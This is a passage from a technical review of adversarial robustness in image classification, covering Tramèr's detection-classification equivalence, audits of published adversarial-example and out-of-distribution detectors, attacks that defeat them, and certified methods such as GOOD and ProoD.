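Direct measurements at 4/255 are rarer. *DiffAttack* (2023) tested diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation too. Two classifiers defended this way had about 76% accuracy at 4/255 under an earlier attack, but 63% and 67% under the new one.

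### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, but one can bound it from below using the false positive rate (FPR), the share of attacks missed (FNR) and the classifier's error rate on clean images:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\ge\; 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} - \text{clean error}$$

For instance, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of 19% and a clean error of 5% at an $L_2$ budget of 4. These results imply that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, while the best known classifier reached 10% at that budget. The bound is conservative because it counts an image twice if the system fails on it in two ways.

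The published results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. The table lists seven of the 14, including those by Miller and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues. Budgets written as fractions of 255 are $L_\infty$ budgets.

| Detector | Dataset | Detection budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
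| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | $L_2$, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
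| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Classifiers have improved, but they still fall short of the robust accuracy that these claims imply. The result of Lee and colleagues implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the best model in Bunzel's comparison reaches only 75% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Another detector in the audit, by Ma and Liu, implies 96% at 2/255. None of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel lists for $L_\infty$ attacks reaches 96% even on clean images.

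The numbers are inflated mainly because most of these papers tested a few fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack. Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but these must have been too weak. On MNIST, they reported good detection at an $L_2$ budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. With that budget, an attacker can often replace the image with a real one from another class, which a detector has no basis for rejecting.

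Something similar begins to happen on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best classifier got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label these images, and from their answers the researchers judged that 727 no longer showed their original class. They estimate that people would label about 90% of all the attacked test images correctly, and their projections for ever-larger classifiers level off at about the same accuracy. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector with much more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier that does better than people at 8/255.

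### Could unlimited computing explain the results?

The audit doesn't prove that any detector fails, because the classifier in the theorem is too slow to run. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it has to search all images within 4/255 of the input. Each of the 3,072 values in an image can take up to nine levels, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ images. Gradient descent might find one that the detector accepts, and any accepted image will do if the detector is robust, but it isn't guaranteed to find one. So the detectors' results could all be correct if slow classifiers can be far more robust than fast ones.

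Tramèr thinks detection is unlikely to be easier than classification. Researchers have proved that, for one artificial task, robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new images. Tramèr's construction of a classifier from a detector needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses unlimited computing only when it classifies.

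Bartoldson and colleagues have since shown that scale helps. They beat the previous record by three percentage points, using more computing for training and up to 500 million training images, most of them synthetic. But a gain from more training and data gives little reason to think that a slow search around each input would turn a simple statistical test into a record-breaking classifier.

Certified methods avoid the problem of weak attacks because they come with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds. Tramèr found a close match between a certified classifier at one budget and a certified detector at twice that budget. A classifier by Zhang and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. At a fixed budget of 8/255, certified accuracy was 37%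 with rejection and 33% without it. The match is only suggestive, because unlimited computing could clearly improve certification, for example by checking every image within the budget.

Certified classifiers have improved at smaller budgets. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports 71.8% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, up from 62.9% for a method published the year before. By the converse theorem, a certified detector at 4/255 would have to reach about 72% to match this result.

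### Where the equivalence stops

The theorem requires a detector that withstands every perturbation within the budget. A detector that catches only attackers who ignore it doesn't yield the theorem's classifier, because the search in step 2 may find an accepted input with a wrong label that those attackers would never have tried. Detection can therefore be much easier than classification when attackers ignore the detector. The theorem also covers only decisions about single images, so it doesn't apply to tests on whole sets of images, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues.

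The proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which some attacks lack. An adversarial patch covers one connected area of an image, and researchers usually measure its size by that area. An attacker can change the top left corner with one small patch and the bottom right corner with another. Making both changes with a single patch would mean covering most of the image, which is far more than the area of the two small patches combined.

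The theorem doesn't cover natural OOD inputs. A photograph of a zebra isn't within 8/255 of any vehicle image, so a system can be perfectly robust in Tramèr's sense and still classify the zebra as a truck. A system could also reject every zebra without being any better at classifying vehicles under attack.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), a study of how attackers copy a model by querying it, extends the argument to OOD detectors that stay reliable under perturbation. Someone who has such a detector and knows the labels of the in-distribution data can also classify robustly. The argument needs the labels because finding an image near the input that looks in-distribution doesn't reveal its class.

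### Detectors since the audit

Some recent work follows the advice on evaluation more closely. *Learning to Verify* (2026) sets its threshold so that the detector rejects 5% of clean images, and attacks each competing detector through that detector's own score. One of its results shows why such attacks matter, since removing a component that improved accuracy on clean images made the detector better at ranking adaptive attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) fixes a target false positive rate of 2%, but its three test settings, which vary the dataset and the attack, don't include attacks aimed at the detector.

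Many papers still report mainly the AUROC. Tramèr left out detectors for which this was the only figure, but an AUROC of $A$ does set a loose limit on the errors. At the best threshold,

$$\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} \le \sqrt{2(1 - A)}$$

because a curve that never rises more than $J$ above the diagonal has an area of at most $1 - (1-J)^2/2$ beneath it. With an AUROC of 0.998, the two error rates add up to at most 6%. If that held for every attack within 8/255 and the classifier had a clean error of 5%, it would imply a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 4/255, probably better than any that exists. For the CLIP-based detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, whose AUROC averaged 0.793 under adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, the limit is 64%, which implies nothing remarkable.

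A more recent detector passes the check for the same reason. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reuses a detector built for one classifier on another, and tests it at 8/255 with four attacks that target the classifier and detector together. The AUROC averaged 0.877 and the detection accuracy 70.8% across CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. If half the test images were clean, the FPR and FNR add up to 58%, so at least one is 29% or more. The classifier still labelled about 9% of the attacked images correctly, so the robust accuracy with detection was at most about 80%. That is below the estimated 86% for the best CIFAR-10 classifier at 4/255, so the result is plausible. The result may still be too high, because the attacks always weighted fooling the classifier and evading the detector equally, and another weighting might have worked better.

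## Can small perturbations defeat OOD detectors, and does training help?

On CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 makes several standard OOD detectors do much worse than guessing. Training against such attacks helps, but most of the reported gains shrank or vanished when other researchers tested larger perturbations or better attacks.

### Attacking the score

Let $S(x)$ be a detector's score, which is higher for inputs that look less familiar. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, write the attack as PGD on this score:

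$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\, d \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x S(x^{t})\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The direction $d$ is +1 for a familiar input, so gradient ascent makes the detector reject it. For an unfamiliar input, $d$ is −1, so gradient descent makes the detector accept it.

Researchers disagree about whether a defence has to protect both familiar and unfamiliar inputs from perturbation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, protect both, and count a slightly perturbed image of a stop sign as familiar because it still shows a stop sign. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, protect only unfamiliar inputs. They argue that some perturbations make a familiar image so atypical that rejecting it is reasonable, and that robustness on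 familiar images reduces accuracy.

Whether an attacker perturbs the familiar images, the unfamiliar ones or both has a large effect on the results. Suppose a detector uses confidence, and two familiar images have confidences of 0.95 and 0.90 while two unfamiliar ones have 0.60 and 0.52. The AUROC is 1. If the attacker can shift any confidence by 0.2, attacking only one of the two groups leaves the AUROC at 1. Attacking both lowers the familiar images to 0.75 and 0.70 and raises the unfamiliar ones to 0.80 and 0.72, which reduces the AUROC to 0.25.

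### Standard detectors

Chen and colleagues attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255. They tested four detectors on a DenseNet: plain confidence, Mahalanobis distance, ODIN and outlier exposure. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and nudges the image towards higher confidence before scoring it. Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on a large collection of unrelated images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

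| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.719 | 0.024 | 0.985 | 0.733 |
| ODIN | 0.939 | 0.285 | 0.836 | 0.210 | 0.988 | 0.754 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.885 | 0.325 | 0.709 | 0.179 | 0.983 | 0.705 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.877 | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.961 |

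The detectors were more robust on traffic signs, but the AUROC makes some of these results look better than they are. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the traffic signs, the confidence detector accepted 1.1% of unfamiliar images before the attack and 97.6% after it.

The Mahalanobis detector may be weaker than its row suggests. It also nudges each image before scoring it, and the attack ignored this step.

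### Large pretrained models

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, asked whether better features would help. The task was to tell CIFAR-100 images (familiar) from CIFAR-10 images (unfamiliar), which is hard because the two datasets look alike. A large Vision Transformer, pretrained on a much bigger dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, reached an AUROC of 0.980 with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with about 0.96 for people.

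Fort attacked only the unfamiliar images, using 128 of them and a budget of 1/255:

| Detector | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP | 0.947 | below 0.1 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance is an image's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the training set as a whole. The CLIP detector did worst under attack, even though it is given the names of the familiar and unfamiliar classes in advance and compares each image with them. Averaging the relative Mahalanobis scores of two networks raised the AUROC under attack to 0.786, from about 0.69 for either network alone.

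These results depend heavily on image size. CIFAR images have 32 × 32 pixels, but the network takes 384 × 384 inputs, so Fort enlarged the images and let the attacker change the enlarged version. This gave the attacker 144 separately adjustable pixels for each original one. When the attacker could change only the original pixels, the AUROC fell no lower than 0.931 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.901 for the relative version. An attacker who submits small image files would face this harder task.

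Obviously unfamiliar images are not safer either. On house numbers from SVHN, which look nothing like CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector's performance fell from 0.994 to 0.345 when the attacker could change the enlarged images.

### Why training on outliers isn't enough

Outlier exposure worked best on clean images in Chen and colleagues' comparison, but it failed under attack on both CIFAR datasets. It failed because a training outlier constrains the network's output at one point but does little to constrain it at nearby points.

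Suppose a two-class linear model has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.05, and training has lowered its margin on some outlier to exactly 0. Its confidence on that outlier is then 50%, the minimum for two classes. If an attacker moves every pixel value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the margin, the margin becomes 0.05 × 3,072 × 8/255 = 4.8 and the confidence rises to 99%. Adding noisy copies of the outlier to the training set would hardly help, because the effects of random pixel changes on the margin mostly cancel out.

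Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on random noise, but the networks were still highly confident about some images close to the noise. Meinke and colleagues found the same problem with photographs. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure, an attack on unfamiliar SVHN images with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) cut the AUROC from 0.973 to 0.000.

### Training on perturbed outliers

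Hein and colleagues responded with adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). They used PGD to change each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel, searching for the version on which the network was most confident, and then trained the network to be less confident on that version. This protects against small perturbations of the noise images, but not of in-distribution images.

Chen and colleagues extended the idea to both sides in a method called ALOE. It trains on perturbed familiar images and perturbed outliers at once:

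$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\bigr] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(k \mid x+\delta)\Bigr]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on the familiar data $D_{\text{in}}$. The second term uses $D_{\text{out}}$, a large collection of unrelated images, and its loss is smallest when all $K$ classes get the same probability. With ten classes, this loss is 2.3 for an even spread and 6.1 if one class gets 99% and the others share the rest. PGD searches for the perturbation that makes this loss largest, and training then pushes the prediction back towards an even spread. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

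Chen and colleagues also left out parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives AUROCs with a budget of 1/255 for both training and attack.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed familiar images only | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.413 |
| Perturbed familiar images, clean outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.538 |
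| Perturbed familiar images and outliers (ALOE) | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.612 |

Perturbing the outliers during training raised the AUROC under attack by 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.07 on CIFAR-100, with almost no loss on clean images. But even with an AUROC of 0.913, the detector is weak. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 54% of the attacked unfamiliar images.

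### Two broken defences

Most randomly chosen outliers are easy to reject, so a network learns little from them. ATOM, a 2021 method by the same five researchers, therefore selects harder outliers for training. It defends only against perturbed unfamiliar images. The researchers reported nearly perfect detection under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, both for ATOM and for their own version of ACET.

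Meinke and colleagues attacked the released models with a perturbation budget of 0.01, less than a third of what the models were trained to withstand. The table gives AUROCs for attacks that perturb only the unfamiliar images.

| Model | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | Other CIFAR dataset, clean | Other CIFAR dataset, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.086 | 0.937 | 0.144 |
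| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 0.936 | 0.002 | 0.643 | 0.002 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.805 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 0.902 | 0.000 | 0.798 | 0.002 |

Only ACET on CIFAR-10 held up. The other three had looked robust because the earlier attacks were too weak.

These detectors are hard to attack because their training makes confidence nearly constant around outliers, so the gradient there may be exactly zero. For example, suppose confidence depends on the output of one ReLU, $\max(0, t-1)$, and an outlier has $t = 0.2$. The output stays at 0 for small changes in $t$, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The perturbation budget may still allow an image with $t = 3$, on which the network is confident.

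Meinke and colleagues dealt with this by running several attacks from several starting points and keeping the highest confidence they found:

- They ran PGD for 200 steps with momentum, starting with large steps. Each time a step failed to raise the confidence, they halved the step size.
- They started PGD from seven points: a version of the image with less contrast, three random points within the budget, and three copies of the image with very faint noise.
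- They ran a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with 500 steps and five restarts.
- They also used the Square attack, which needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

All of these attacks targeted the final score that the detector used.

Meinke and colleagues then retrained both methods with their own network design and outliers, and the pattern reversed. With SVHN as the unfamiliar data, ATOM on CIFAR-100 kept an AUROC of 0.670 under attack, while ACET on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.046. They conclude that both methods are unreliable to train and sometimes produce almost no robustness. The ATOM model that resisted the attack classified only 68.3% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary network.

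### Larger budgets and generated outliers

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, retested earlier defences with a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is usual for CIFAR-10 classifiers. They said the defences had looked strong because some earlier tests, including ALOE's original test, used very small budgets, and others attacked the classifier instead of the detector.

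They used OSAD, a defence that adds layers to remove noise from the network's features, to show how much the second mistake matters. Its detection AUROC was 0.813 when they perturbed familiar images to fool the classifier, but fell to 0.544 when they perturbed the same kind of images to fool the detector.

Their own method, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), addresses another weakness of ALOE and ATOM, which is that a fixed collection of outliers covers only a small part of what a detector may meet. ATD has three parts:

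1. An adversarially trained classifier, with its last layer removed, turns each image into features.
2. A generator learns to produce artificial features that look as if they came from familiar images.
3. A discriminator learns to tell the features of familiar images from the generated ones and from those of real outliers, in this case photographs of food.

During training, PGD perturbs the in-distribution images and the real outliers, but not the generated features, because the generator is already trained to produce features that the discriminator misclassifies.

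The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each AUROC is an average over eight unfamiliar datasets, and the ALOE detector uses the network's confidence as its score.

| Method | Clean | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
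| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

When both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked, every earlier method had an AUROC below 0.5. ATD stayed above 0.5, even though Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps and most of the other methods with ten. On CIFAR-100, however, ATD's AUROC was only 0.553.

ATD depends on the robustness of its features. Replacing them with features from an ordinarily trained network lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 under the two-sided attack from 0.693 to 0.029. Like the Bayesian last layer, the discriminator gives the same output for any two inputs with the same features.

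Training a detector to catch perturbed outliers can also make it easier to trick into rejecting familiar data. In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that perturbing only the outliers during training moved the boundary closer to the familiar data. Outliers became harder to pass off as familiar, but a smaller perturbation could push a familiar point across the boundary.

### Synthetic outliers and stable features

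Later methods are designed to place outliers closer to the familiar data. RODEO (2024) trains on synthetic outliers and relies on large pretrained models. AROS (Mirzaei and Mathis) needs neither extra images nor a pretrained model. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features from an adversarially trained classifier, then uses points with very low density under that distribution as artificial outliers.

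AROS also tries to make perturbations die out inside the network. It treats the features as the starting point $z(0)$ of a process that changes over time:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

An equilibrium is a point where $h(z) = 0$, so the process stops there. It is stable if points that start nearby stay near it, and in AROS they should also move back to it. Training encourages this by penalising the derivatives of $h$ when they don't pull strongly enough towards the equilibrium. The aim is for familiar and unfamiliar inputs to settle at well-separated equilibria. A final layer then outputs the probability that an input is unfamiliar.

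Suppose a single number $z$ changes at the rate $h(z) = z - z^3$, so that every positive starting point ends at 1 ("familiar") and every negative one at −1 ("unfamiliar"). A perturbation that moves the start from 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't change the result, but one that moves it from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the result and the process enlarges the difference from 0.2 to 2. Stability therefore protects inputs that start well inside the right region, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a given image does.

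Mirzaei and Mathis tested AROS and earlier defences against three attacks on the detector's score, which perturbed both familiar and unfamiliar images by up to 8/255. The attacks were PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, AutoAttack, and Adaptive AutoAttack, a variant that adjusts its settings as it runs. The table gives AUROCs for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
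|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.942 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| ALOE | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.148 | 0.115 |
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.362 | 0.348 |
| RODEO | 0.756 | 0.378 | 0.359 | 0.323 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.789 | 0.764 |

ATD scored 0.693 in its inventors' test but 0.371 in Mirzaei and Mathis's. They attribute the difference to the choice of unfamiliar data, since the earlier average included easy datasets such as MNIST. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, AROS's score fell from 0.743 on clean images to 0.652 under Adaptive AutoAttack, and RODEO's fell from 0.615 to 0.267.

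These attacks are adaptive in that they use the detector's own score to guide the perturbation. In the name "Adaptive AutoAttack", however, "adaptive" means that the attack tunes itself, not that it was designed to get around AROS's stabilising layer.

Two of Mirzaei and Mathis's own results suggest that an attack designed for this purpose might do better. When they kept the adversarially trained features but trained the later layers without the stability terms, the AUROC under PGD was only 0.176. So an attacker can change these features enough to mislead a detector, though not necessarily one with different later layers. AROS also still scored 0.567 with features from a network that had no adversarial training, which is surprisingly high, since ATD collapsed in a similar test on different data.

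The stabilising layer may correct the perturbed features. It may instead shrink the gradients so much that PGD can't find the perturbations that would work. AutoAttack normally includes a gradient-free search, which may find some perturbations that PGD misses, but such searches are usually weaker than gradient-based ones when useful gradients exist. A more direct test would be to perturb an unfamiliar image until its features match those of a familiar one, because this attack wouldn't need gradients from the stabilising layer.

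### Sharpness-aware training

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, address a problem with adversarial training itself. It makes the loss change abruptly as the weights change, which can keep training from settling on good features. Their method, SaGD, looks for weights around which the loss is flat:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta)$$

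This resembles adversarial training, but $\delta$ changes the weights instead of the image. The full method adapts the formula to curved spaces because SaGD places its features on a sphere and in a hyperbolic space. SaGD also uses ordinary adversarial training on familiar images, but it does not train on outliers. An image's score is the distance from its features to those of its $k$-th nearest training image.

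SaGD's reported results are much higher than those of AROS. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and six unfamiliar datasets, SaGD had an AUROC of 0.958 on clean images, 0.947 under PGD and 0.930 under AutoAttack. Most of the benefit came from adversarial training. Averaged over clean images and five attacks, the AUROC was 0.948 for the full method, 0.945 without the search for flat weights and 0.804 without adversarial training.

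However, the attacks in this comparison were probably weak. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC was higher under PGD (0.881) than on clean images (0.873). A competent attack on the detector's score shouldn't raise AUROC, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Li and colleagues took their attacks from a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers, and OSAD showed that such attacks are a poor test of a detector.

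Their results for undefended detectors also suggest that their attack was weaker than one aimed at the detector's score. A Mahalanobis detector with no adversarial training scored 0.736 under PGD at 8/255. Chen and colleagues attacked the score directly and brought a Mahalanobis detector down to 0.325 with an eighth of that budget, though on a different network. SaGD's 0.930 is therefore not comparable with AROS's 0.764, which was measured on a harder pair of datasets and under attacks on the detector's own score.

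## What can be proved about confidence under attack?

For many unfamiliar images, researchers can prove that no small perturbation makes a network highly confident. The best method does this without losing accuracy on clean images, but its proofs are too weak to guarantee useful detection at a strict threshold. For familiar images, other methods can guarantee that a set of labels contains the right one at a chosen rate, even under attack, but this makes the sets larger.

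A certificate for an OOD input $z$ is a number $c$ with a proof that

$$\max_{\|x' - z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{Conf}(x') \le c$$

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein show in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that no perturbation of one chimpanzee photograph within a budget of 0.01 can make their CIFAR-10 network more than 22.7% confident in any class. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, the network's highest confidence can never be below 10%.

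An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case confidence. If the best attack on an image reaches 35% confidence and the certificate is 40%, the true worst case is between the two. The worst-case AUROC likewise lies between the AUROC under the best attack and a guaranteed AUROC. The guaranteed AUROC is computed by replacing the confidence on every unfamiliar image with its certified limit and comparing these limits with the network's confidence on clean familiar images. No attack on the unfamiliar images can push the AUROC below this value.

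### Interval bounds

The usual way to get such limits is interval bound propagation. It works through the network layer by layer, replacing each number with a range that is certain to contain it.

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2$$

Here $m$ is the margin between two classes. At the input (0.6, 0.4) the neurons output 0.8 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.6 and the confidence 65%. With a budget of 0.1, $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The ranges then follow:

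- $h_1$ is largest when $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, which gives 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. Its smallest value is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- $h_2$ lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- $m$ is at most 1.1 − 0 = 1.1 and at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

A margin of 1.1 corresponds to 75% confidence, so no perturbation within the budget can take the confidence above 75%.

The true maximum is 67%. Both neurons stay on throughout this region, so the margin is $x_1$, which can't exceed 0.7. The interval bound is too high because it combines the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, and no single input produces both. This overestimate grows from layer to layer, and in a deep network with ordinary training the bound on confidence is usually so close to 100% that it is useless.

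For a whole layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, let $W_+$ contain only the positive weights and $W_-$ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The upper and lower limits are

$$\overline{h} = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_+\overline{x} + W_-\underline{x} + b\bigr), \qquad \underline{h} = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_+\underline{x} + W_-\overline{x} + b\bigr)$$

Calculating the limits takes little more computation than running the network twice. The limits also have gradients with respect to the weights, so training can tighten them.

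### Training on the bound

Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), does this with a large collection of outlier images. For each outlier, interval bounds limit how far any logit can rise above any other. If the largest of these limits is $u$, the confidence under attack is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-u}}$$

With ten classes and $u = 1$, that is 23%. Early in training $u$ can be very large, so GOOD minimises $\log(u^2/2 + 1)$ instead of $u$, and $u = 1{,}000$ adds only 13 to the loss. Training also starts with a small budget and increases it gradually.

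For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from a collection that still included some pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes. A network can only guarantee low confidence on those pictures by becoming less confident about familiar images too. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore tried applying the worst-case loss only to the easiest outliers in each batch, such as the easiest 80%, and an ordinary loss to the rest.

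The table compares GOOD to outlier exposure, which trains on clean outliers, and to ACET, which trains on perturbed outliers. The last three columns are AUROCs, and the attacks change only the unfamiliar images.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Method | Accuracy | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 (budget 0.03) | Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0 |
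| | GOOD, all outliers | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (budget 0.01) | Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| | ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| | GOOD, 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| | GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| MNIST, letters (budget 0.3) | Outlier exposure | 99.4% | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0 |
| | GOOD, all outliers | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |

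A guaranteed AUROC of 0 means that interval bounds can't prove anything about that network, not that an attack can bring the detector's AUROC down to 0. ACET may well be more robust than GOOD on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC of 0.745 depends on how strong the attack was.

The guarantee is excellent for telling house numbers from photographs of objects. It is weak for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, where the version trained on 80% of outliers guarantees a value below that of random guessing. That value is still higher than the 0.110 to which an actual attack reduced outlier exposure, so this version is provably better in the worst case. On letters, the guaranteed value is far below the value measured under attack, and the true worst case could lie anywhere between them.

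GOOD's accuracy is close to that of an ordinary network of the same design, which got 90.1% on CIFAR-10. An earlier network that used interval bounds to certify the labels of familiar images, with a budget of 2/255, classified only 71.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. GOOD loses less accuracy because it restricts the network only around outliers.

However, this design limits accuracy because interval bounds work only for fairly shallow networks. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with a different collection of outliers, it reached about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for an ordinary ResNet18. Their attempts to train it on CIFAR-100 produced networks with less than 25% accuracy.

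### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

Meinke and colleagues' own method, ProoD, uses separate networks for the two jobs. A small discriminator estimates the probability $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ that an image is in-distribution, and an ordinary classifier estimates the class probabilities $p(k \mid x, \text{in})$. If the image is out-of-distribution, every class gets $1/K$. The combined prediction is

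$$p(k \mid x) = p(k \mid x, \text{in})\, p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\bigr)$$

The classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, so however badly an attacker fools it,

$$\max_{x'} \text{Conf}(x') \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\, \max_{x'} p(\text{in} \mid x')$$

Only the discriminator needs a certificate, so the classifier can be any network. If interval bounds show that $p(\text{in} \mid x')$ stays below 0.2 and there are ten classes, the confidence stays below 28%. The discriminator has only five layers plus pooling, and training it requires one bound per outlier instead of one for every pair of classes.

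The discriminator is a poor detector by itself, with a clean AUROC of 0.726 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The classifier, which also trains on outliers, detects clean unfamiliar images, and the discriminator limits the damage when an attacker perturbs them.

Training treats in-distribution images and worst-case outliers as equally common, so in normal use the discriminator too readily classifies images as outliers. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to its logit before they train the classifier. The correction improves clean detection but weakens the certificate. If the discriminator's logit for an outlier is at most −1 under attack, the confidence is at most 34%. Adding 3, the value used for CIFAR-10, raises the limit on the logit to 2 and the limit on the confidence to 89%.

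The next table gives their results with a budget of 0.01. The animal classifier distinguishes nine types of animal in ImageNet photographs.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Method | Accuracy | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
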